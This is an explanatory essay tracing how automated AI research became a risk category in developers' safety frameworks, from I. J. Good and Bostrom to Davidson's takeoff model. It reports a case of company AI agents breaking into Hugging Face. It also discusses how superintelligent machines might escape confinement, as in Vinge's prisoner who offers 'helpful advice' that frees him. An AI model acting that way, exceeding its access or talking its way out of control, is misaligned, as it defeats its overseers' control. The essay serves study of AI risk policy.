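# Where the Idea of AI Research Automation as a Separate Risk Category Came From

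## What a capability threshold is and how influence on it can be traced

AI research automation, or AI R&D automation, is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering work that produces better AI systems. Several of the companies that build the most capable models treat it as a separate danger. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published a safety policy that lists capabilities they consider dangerous, and all three lists include automated AI research alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

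Automating AI research does no direct harm, unlike explaining how to culture a pathogen, which puts a weapon within somebody's reach. The worry is about what comes afterwards. In the change history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for adding the category in October 2024. AI might advance too fast for the company to evaluate and address new risks, and success at AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

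The idea is much older than the companies. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines. Forecasters later built numerical models of how fast this process might run. Outside evaluators, chiefly METR and Epoch AI, then began to measure how close real systems were to it. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Epoch AI is an institute that collects data on AI training. Any of these sources could have given the policy writers their idea.

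### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reproduces their central promise, to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

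Four more companies joined the promise later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025 and ranked automated AI research among the three dangers they most often cover. The ranking is right but somewhat overstates how common the category is. According to METR's list, six of the twelve developers name AI research or self-improvement (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon), while at least ten name cyberattacks. Meta's policy has no category for AI research, and xAI and Naver use the wider heading "loss of control".

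The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still used the word "voluntary" when it announced version 3.0 of its own. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe its thresholds, so a category that a company once chose for itself can become part of a legal requirement.

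### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind, for example, takes a field such as cybersecurity, identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm in it, and sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. It calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level.

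Safeguards come in two broad kinds. Security measures protect a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model by filtering dangerous requests, checking who gets access, and monitoring. Because companies now use their own AI systems internally, some measures start well before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use a model, and protection against misuse after public release.

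Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, had the plainest rule linking capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the company had already put the required safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. If a model passed a threshold before the safeguards were in place, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

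OpenAI uses two levels. A model at "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It also cited a July incident in which the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. In September, with more evidence, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown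 security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step.

Anthropic at first used tests specified in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Since October 2024 it has instead asked its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, on the grounds that fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms. In its running notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's AI research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like.

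Anthropic has also softened the consequences of crossing a threshold. Its 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the industry. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

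At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects and keep complete logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour. The industry recommendation is far more demanding. Under it, a developer should argue convincingly that no user, no insider (including the chief executive) and no model acting alone is likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to this standard unilaterally, but it promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

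### What AI research consists of, and effective compute

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, they train it further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Researchers try to improve both stages by proposing changes to the model's architecture, data or training procedure. Engineers write the code and keep thousands of chips working together. The team tests each change at small scale, studies the results, and uses whatever worked in the next large run. Many ideas fail, and each trial uses chip time that could have gone to another.

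AI systems took over parts of this work some time ago. METR noted in August 2024 that language models were already generating data on which developers trained other models. By September 2026, models were also helping with experiments, algorithms and coding, according to a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, summarised in Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Helping with these tasks is far from running the whole cycle, and a developer can set its threshold at various points in between.

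Effective compute can help show whether automation is speeding up AI development. Developers improve models partly by using more computation for training and partly by finding better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. Effective compute combines the two in one number, the amount of computation the same result would have needed with older methods.

Suppose last year's model took 100 units of computation to train. This year the developer uses 300 units and has also found methods that are three times as efficient. Matching the new model with last year's methods would have taken 900 units, so effective compute has grown 9×. Because gains multiply, repeating both next year would bring effective compute to 8,100 units, or 81× the original amount. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses these same factors to explain what the company would count as a doubled rate of progress, which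 is an 81× gain in one year where 9× had been normal.

Effective compute has also been used to schedule safety testing. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown 4× or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. A developer whose effective compute grew steadily at 9× a year would reach the 4× mark after about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would trigger an assessment first.

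Effective compute is an estimate, and its least certain part is the efficiency factor. Chip time is easy to count, but a figure like "three times as efficient" depends on the task used to compare old and new methods, since a method can save a lot of compute on one task and little on another. Gains from post-training are hard to express as effective compute, which may be why Anthropic tracked them by calendar time.

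### What the developers have called the category

The wording of each threshold matters a good deal, but the names alone show some change. The dates for Anthropic come from the company's change history, and most of the names come from METR's two surveys.

| Date | Policy | Name of the category |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | Autonomous replication |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, first version | Autonomy |
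| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, first version | Machine Learning R&D (and, separately, Autonomy) |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 | AI R&D |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 | AI R&D, now in two levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | AI Self-improvement |
| In force December 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Machine Learning R&D |
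| February 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Automated R&D |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Automated R&D (in full, "Automated R&D in key domains") |

Anthropic and OpenAI began with a category for autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself without human help. Autonomous replication is the case in which a model obtains resources and keeps copies of itself running. By April 2025 both companies had moved from autonomy to AI research as a category. Google DeepMind had both categories from the start and had dropped the separate autonomy category by version 3.0 of its framework.

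An idea can be older than its name, however. In August 2024, two months before Anthropic set a threshold for automated AI research, METR already counted it among the dangers that all three frameworks described.

The names may well change again. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing papers that it was considering amending its policy to include human control over AI development. Anthropic also wrote there that it had not yet classed any model as past the point of dramatic acceleration. That last statement may be out of date. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, cites a Financial Times report from later in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

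### Telling influence from resemblance

Safety policies, unlike academic papers, seldom cite the sources of their ideas. Anthropic's note on its 2024 addition gives the company's reasons but names no author. Readers who know the literature will recognise the old argument about machines that improve machines, and may conclude that Anthropic took the idea from earlier writers.

When two texts share an idea, the earlier one may have influenced the later. But AI researchers who already use models to write their code could easily have the same idea independently, or both texts may draw on a third. Influence can also run in an unexpected direction. METR's 2024 survey arranged three companies' policies under common headings, so a company that drafted its own policy from that survey would be borrowing from its competitors through an evaluator.

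Evidence that a source influenced a policy comes in five grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. Citation. The developer names the source in the policy. Anthropic's 2023 policy acknowledges that its safety levels loosely follow the US government's biosafety levels, and its 2026 policy describes the security it recommends by reference to "SL4", a level defined by the research institute RAND. Both show where Anthropic found a model for its safeguards. Neither bears on where it got the idea that automated AI research is dangerous.
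2. Consultation. The developer thanks the source's authors, or one side reports that the authors advised on the draft. This establishes contact, but leaves open what the advice was and whether the company took it.
3. Shared content. A number or definition from the source turns up in the policy without a citation. How much this proves depends on how peculiar the item is. Anyone might choose a factor of two. A definition with the same unusual exceptions is much harder to reach twice by accident.
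4. Shared people or funding. An author of the source went to work for the developer, say, or one donor paid for both. This identifies a route that the idea could have taken, without showing that it took it. AI safety is a small field and such ties are common.
5. Resemblance alone. The source came first and the policy is like it. This is compatible with influence, with a common ancestor and with independent invention.

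Each grade applies to a single claim, because a company might cite an evaluator for a set of test tasks but get its view that the tested ability is dangerous from elsewhere. Claims by interested parties need particular care. METR writes that it introduced the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023, which would make it the source of the whole format, but a statement from the companies would be stronger evidence than METR's own. Even if METR is right, a company could have adopted the format and taken its list of dangers from somewhere else.

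## The intelligence explosion argument from I. J. Good to Nick Bostrom

Irving John Good was a statistician and early advocate of Bayesian methods who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. The timeline dates the first version of Good's own idea to 1959, but later writers mostly quote the 1965 version.

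### Good's argument and the condition he attached to it

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument itself a single paragraph. Most of the paper's fifty or so pages concern the human brain, how it holds meaning and how it recalls things, because Good thought a designer would need to understand human thought better before building such a machine. Nor did he intend a warning. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The argument runs as follows:

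1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

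The first three steps of Good's argument are hard to fault, since a machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task also outperforms them at design. The fourth step is weaker, because Good had shown only that the machine could design a better one. An explosion also requires that it does so, that each new machine improves on the last by a margin that does not shrink, and that nothing else needed runs short. Most later writing about the argument concerns this step.

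Several later writers leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both end the quotation just before it. The argument for an explosion doesn't need this condition, though docility would affect what people could do afterwards. It is also a strange safeguard, because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to restrain it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought Good had seen the runaway clearly but avoided its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

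### Machines that design machines

Good defined his machine as a superb designer, which leaves open whether anyone could build it. Chalmers broke the question into stages. He used "AI" for a machine as intelligent as the average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the cleverest person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, each time "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a nuclear war stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He allowed up to centuries for AI to arrive and up to decades for each later stage. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

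The middle stage, from AI to AI+, depends on how the first human-level machine is made. Some methods can't be extended to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has a similar drawback, because past a certain point a more faithful simulation is only a better copy. But engineers can almost always improve computer programs and learning algorithms, so Chalmers expected that people who had built a human-level machine by machine learning would soon build a better one by the same method.

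Critics can object that human intelligence may already be near the upper limit, or that we may be able to create intelligence only up to our own level. Chalmers granted that both are possible but found neither likely. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit of intelligence.

His more important change, for the history of safety policy, was to show that the argument does not need a notion of intelligence. Many researchers doubt that intelligence is one thing, or that it can be compared between a person and a machine. Chalmers replaced it with what he called a self-amplifying capacity, an ability whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. His example was programming. Most of the capacities people care about, such as doing science, making weapons or taking over the world, are not self-amplifying,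 but the argument requires only that they rise with one that is. The dangerous machine therefore need not outdo everyone at everything, as Good's did, so long as it is good enough at building its successors. Chalmers allowed that a system well below human level overall might start the process, though he was unsure that any such system would exist.

A weakness of this version is that programming ability might increase greatly while the ability to solve scientific or political problems stayed the same, and the explosion would then have little consequence. Chalmers called the link between these capacities a substantive open question, but he suggested as a partial reply that a superb programmer with no talent for chemistry might still be able to write a program that is good at chemistry.

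### Whether each gain produces the next

Good's fourth step depends on what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers (2012), replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, still regarded the thesis as the key issue.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the gains hold steady from one generation to the next. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as intelligent as the starting point, and the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent. Chalmers also considered a series in which the gains shrink, with a 10% improvement leading to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains never raise intelligence more than about 21% above the starting point.

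Chalmers judged diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he suggested that a 10% gain in intelligence would more likely set off breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He argued that even modest differences in design ability among humans lead to large differences in what they design, giving the example that Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance. The comparison credits Turing alone with work he shared with colleagues and the people who built the machines, which weakens the example. Chalmers also argued that even if intelligence improved only a little, a large increase in speed would produce some of the same effects.

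Chalmers himself also raised a difficulty about units. For any scale of intelligence on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. Scores of 100, 110 and 121, for example, rise by 10% each time, but their logarithms (2.000, 2.041 and 2.083) rise by about 0.041 each time, so the percentage gain shrinks. Chalmers asked only that the scale match our intuitions about intelligence, which is reasonable in philosophy but not much help to anyone trying to measure intelligence.

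Counting generations also leaves out how long each one takes. Vinge's main addition to Good was the claim that machines of greater than human intelligence would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". Chalmers called this the speed explosion, tracing it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some finite speed.

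Yudkowsky tried to make the argument quantitative. He argued that the key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to acquire more computing power, faster hardware or better algorithms. He explained it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The number *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

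Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled about every two minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of the fission fragments. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have faded. Had the immediate neutrons alone reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky insisted that he was not arguing by analogy, but the example shows the difference between the return on each cycle and the time a cycle takes, which are easy to confuse. An AI that rewrites its own software or rents more machines benefits at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for it. Economists who later studied automated research kept this distinction and asked whether the returns to software research, *r*, exceed 1.

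Yudkowsky described three cases. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so the return might grow only as the logarithm of the work. With 1,024 units of work and logarithms to base 2, the return is 10 units. Adding those 10 units to the original work raises the return to only about 10.01, and another round adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up. If *k* is well above 1 and the cycle is short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

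Yudkowsky thought the third case was right, and his main evidence was human evolution. The passage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to require exponentially more selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. Even a careful version would concern natural selection, and it would take a large inference to get from that to how much a machine would gain from a year of its own engineering. Yudkowsky knew that he could not calculate *k*. Fermi understood uranium well enough to predict at which layer of bricks his reactor would become self-sustaining, but nobody understood thinking that well. Yudkowsky proposed that theorists write down their assumed curves and check them against the historical record, and he hoped for rough answers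 at best.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, whether it comes from the developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Bostrom called the point at which the system begins to supply most of the effort itself the crossover. After that point, the optimisation power depends mainly on the system's own intelligence, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort available for the next.

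Suppose a system at level 100 does all the research on its own improvement and each year supplies units of effort equal to its level. At first, each point of improvement takes 10 units of effort, so the system gains 100 ÷ 10, or 10 points, in the first year. Later gains depend on how the recalcitrance, the effort needed per point, changes.

| End of year | Recalcitrance halves each year | Recalcitrance stays at 10 | Recalcitrance doubles each year |
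|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 132 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 184.8 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 4 | 332.6 | 146.4 | 119.9 |

With falling recalcitrance, yearly growth rises from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. With constant recalcitrance, it stays at 10%. With rising recalcitrance, it drops from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, which is Chalmers's fading series again, and the system never gets much beyond 121. All three systems stand at 110 after one year, so nobody could tell them apart from that year's result alone.

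Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low near human level, because one important insight might be all that was missing or because the system might be able to take over a great deal of idle hardware. He considered a takeoff lasting decades less likely than a faster one. But the historical evidence for falling recalcitrance is mixed. The archived blog post *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* discusses the steady improvement of computer chips, the usual example of technology speeding up its own progress. In many industries costs fall as cumulative production rises, and production doubles in less time than costs take to halve. Progress that seems to be getting easier may therefore come from growing effort. In much other work, each round of optimisation yields less than the last.

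### One system or a whole economy

Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine" as though one machine would be enough. The economist Robin Hanson doubted this, and he argued the point with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts. ("Foom" was their word for a very sudden takeoff.)

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve its other tools. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the cycle until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He offered a real candidate, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 had proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools.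 The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson concluded from this that a useful tool takes a few key insights and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. Farming and industry had given their pioneers a smaller advantage than earlier transitions had because information leaked, and he expected it to keep leaking. He still expected rapid growth. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had predicted in 1998 that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months.

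Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because it improved the tools but not the brains using them. He argued that all earlier progress had depended on a "protected level" that the progress itself did not change. Natural selection improved animals, but the animals hardly ever improved natural selection, and scientists improved knowledge with the same brains their ancestors had. An AI able to rewrite its own algorithms would have no protected level. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which makes growth compound instead of staying linear. He also argued that such a system should either stall or improve very quickly, since gradual improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

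This last claim is the weakest part of his case. Yudkowsky himself described his comparison with the history of life as "mere analogic reasoning", useful at most for qualitative predictions. Hanson objected that being free to alter one's own design doesn't mean knowing which alterations would help. He also argued that if changes to how minds work mattered most, writing and the scientific method should have driven the great economic transitions, and he thought it implausible that writing had caused farming. By 2011, when the two met for a public debate, they had narrowed their dispute to whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued for a gradual takeoff on different grounds, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will arrive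 before AI that is good at it.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued directly against the idea of a lone self-improving mind in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a situation, so a brain in a vat, however well designed, would be good at nothing in particular. People solve problems with language, books, tools and institutions that others made, and he thought most of our intelligence lies in these rather than in our heads. No human has designed anything smarter than a human, and he expected that if this ever happened, it would be the work of a civilisation over a long time. He also thought the world already contained self-improving systems, above all science, and that they did not explode. Scientists constantly use their results to improve their instruments and methods, yet it takes ever more researchers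 to keep progress roughly steady.

Yudkowsky had answered part of this in 2008. He argued that culture and scientific method do nothing for a chimpanzee, so it is a mistake to overlook the brain merely because all humans have one. This shows that a brain is necessary, which Chollet could accept, but not that one brain is enough. The way developers now build AI weakens Chollet's objection more. A language model starts from a large part of what civilisation has written down, and a developer can run many copies at once, so it is hardly the isolated mind he described. His point about science is harder to answer because it is a claim about rising recalcitrance, and arguing about the nature of minds cannot settle how quickly research gets harder.

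### Defeaters, competition and control

Chalmers took most seriously the obstacles that might keep a machine from designing a better one even though it could. A war or a shortage could intervene, and he noted that most feedback loops in nature stop when some resource runs out. (For automated AI research, later modellers have argued mainly about one resource, the computing power available for experiments.) People might also choose not to build such machines, or forbid them. The machines might decline to build successors, because their designers had made them reluctant or because they saw that a successor would not serve their interests. Chalmers thought the motives of people or machines were the most likely reason the explosion would not happen.

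Vinge had already argued that people would not hold back. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage, he wrote, that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such machines, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power built them first.

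Neither Vinge nor Chalmers expected to control the machines by confining them. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his keepers. Over what felt to him like years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge also doubted that building in strict rules would work, because the rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Chalmers thought machines that answer questions but have no goals of their own were a sensible first step, but unstable in the long run. He put more hope in the first machines' values, since a machine that cares about something has a reason to build successors that care about it too. This demands more than Good's docility, because the values have to survive every generation of redesign.

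### What policy writers could take from the argument

The argument gives a reason to treat research ability as different in kind from the other capabilities on a developer's list. In Chalmers's terms, research skill is a self-amplifying capacity, unlike skill with pathogens or computer intrusion, and as it grows, less time is left to deal with everything else. Anthropic gave two reasons for adding the category, and the first is the same worry.

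The evidence that the policy writers got the idea from these authors is uneven. For Anthropic, there is no citation, which would be the strongest grade of evidence. The evidence for OpenAI is stronger. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, warned that a model able to conduct AI research fully autonomously might set off an "intelligence explosion". This is shared content, the third grade. The phrase is distinctive, but by 2023 it had been in circulation for decades, so it points to the tradition without showing which of its writers OpenAI's staff had read.

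There is some evidence of the fourth grade, shared people. Brundage (2015), then at Arizona State University, reviewed *Superintelligence* and called it a must-read for anyone interested in humanity's long-term future. He later spent several years working on policy at OpenAI. A careful reader of Bostrom therefore worked at a company that went on to write such a policy, but this does not show that he brought the category with him. Anthropic's argument for dropping its unconditional promise to pause closely resembles Vinge's argument against bans, but any company with competitors would think of it, so the resemblance alone does not show influence.

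None of these writers supplied anything that a company could measure. Good's machine has to surpass everyone at everything, and by the time a model passed that test the warning would come too late. Nobody knew the value of Yudkowsky's *k* or how to calculate it. Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance have no units, and Chalmers's thesis can hold on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Vinge came closest. He listed signs that he was right, such as automation reaching higher and higher-level jobs, and a sign that he was wrong, which was computer hardware levelling off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. But these signs would appear in the wider economy, and a developer could not use them to judge whether a new model had crossed a line, or how much faster than usual its research would have to go to count as crossing it.

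## Tom Davidson's takeoff model and the debate over takeoff speed

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the essay "Takeoff speeds". Vinge had expected signs of an intelligence explosion to appear in the wider economy, and Christiano turned this into a numerical test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander quotes the test in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

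A slow takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by about 3%. Christiano also expected weaker AI systems to have large effects well before the most powerful ones arrived, so the upheaval would start earlier in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. He thought he and people like Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether the years before superintelligence would look ordinary.

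### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much effect. He therefore expected someone to build the worse version first, and the world to notice. He thought history mostly fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. By the same reasoning, he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is good at it.

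The best objection, in his view, was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Humans do science, and chimpanzees, their close relatives, do not. If the worse version of a powerful AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the takeoff would be abrupt. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers train every intermediate system to be useful. This reply assumes that usefulness rises steadily with training, and it fails if some necessary ability arrives late whatever the developer wants. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

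Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, later restated the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives the example of an economy whose successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, so the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. Christiano had guessed a ratio of about 2, while Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2.

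By this measure a fast takeoff would be rare in history. The ratios were between 2 and 3 from 1100 to 1913 and have been below 2 since. In work for the research group AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for precedents and found a plausible one around the start of agriculture in about 9000 BC, though records from that time are sparse.

Economic output is a poor warning sign, however, because regulation or caution could keep a capable system out of use for years. Davidson pointed out that economic effects may therefore appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. He separated "capabilities takeoff", how fast AI improves, from "impact takeoff", how fast it changes the world, and built his model mainly to forecast the first. Capabilities are a much better measure for a developer deciding whether to release a model, since it can test the model but can't wait for next year's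 GDP figures.

### Growth economics and bottlenecks

Economists had already studied what happens when machines take over research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the continuation of an old process in which looms, steam engines and computers replaced people at particular tasks. AI can help produce ideas as well as goods, and its help with ideas matters more for growth because new ideas can improve the machines that produce the next ones. They considered whether this process could reach infinite growth in finite time, citing Good and Vinge for the idea.

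Aghion and colleagues contrasted this with an effect named after the economist William Baumol. Televisions have become much cheaper to make while teaching has not, and more televisions can't substitute for teachers. People therefore spend a growing share of their income on things that are hard to improve, which holds back overall growth. They concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential but hard to improve.

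Research may work the same way. Suppose a project needs equal hours of coding and of judging results, and a machine takes over all the coding. The researcher can now spend the whole day judging, so the project goes twice as fast. It can't go faster than that, however fast the machine codes, unless extra code can partly make up for less judgement. Most of the dispute between economists and people who expect an intelligence explosion is about how far one kind of research work can replace another.

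Another idea from growth economics is that research gets harder as it proceeds. In a semi-endogenous growth model, constant research effort produces slowing progress, so effort has to keep growing to maintain the pace. A modeller can use this idea to estimate Bostrom's recalcitrance from past spending and results.

### Davidson's model step by step

In early 2023 Davidson published a draft report for Open Philanthropy that combined these economic ideas with Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast from the foundation. Bio Anchors used the computation needed to train human-level AI with 2020 methods, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that amount, and the rate at which training runs grow. It assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson 2023) describes two main changes. Davidson made progress depend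 on how much people spend on research, and he let AI do part of that research before it could do everything.

The model measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a leak but not fitting the new pipe. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

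Davidson admitted that the 20% mark is somewhat arbitrary. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it pays for labour, so AI that could do a fifth of that labour would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. He thought 5% was too low because a single invention, such as self-driving vehicles, might reach it, and 50% was too high because the world might already have changed beyond recognition by then.

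Davidson's median estimate was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run he used for comparison had taken about 3 × 10²⁴, some 300 billion times fewer. Better algorithms can close part of this gap, so the model measures training in effective compute, which counts algorithmic improvements as well as the number of operations.

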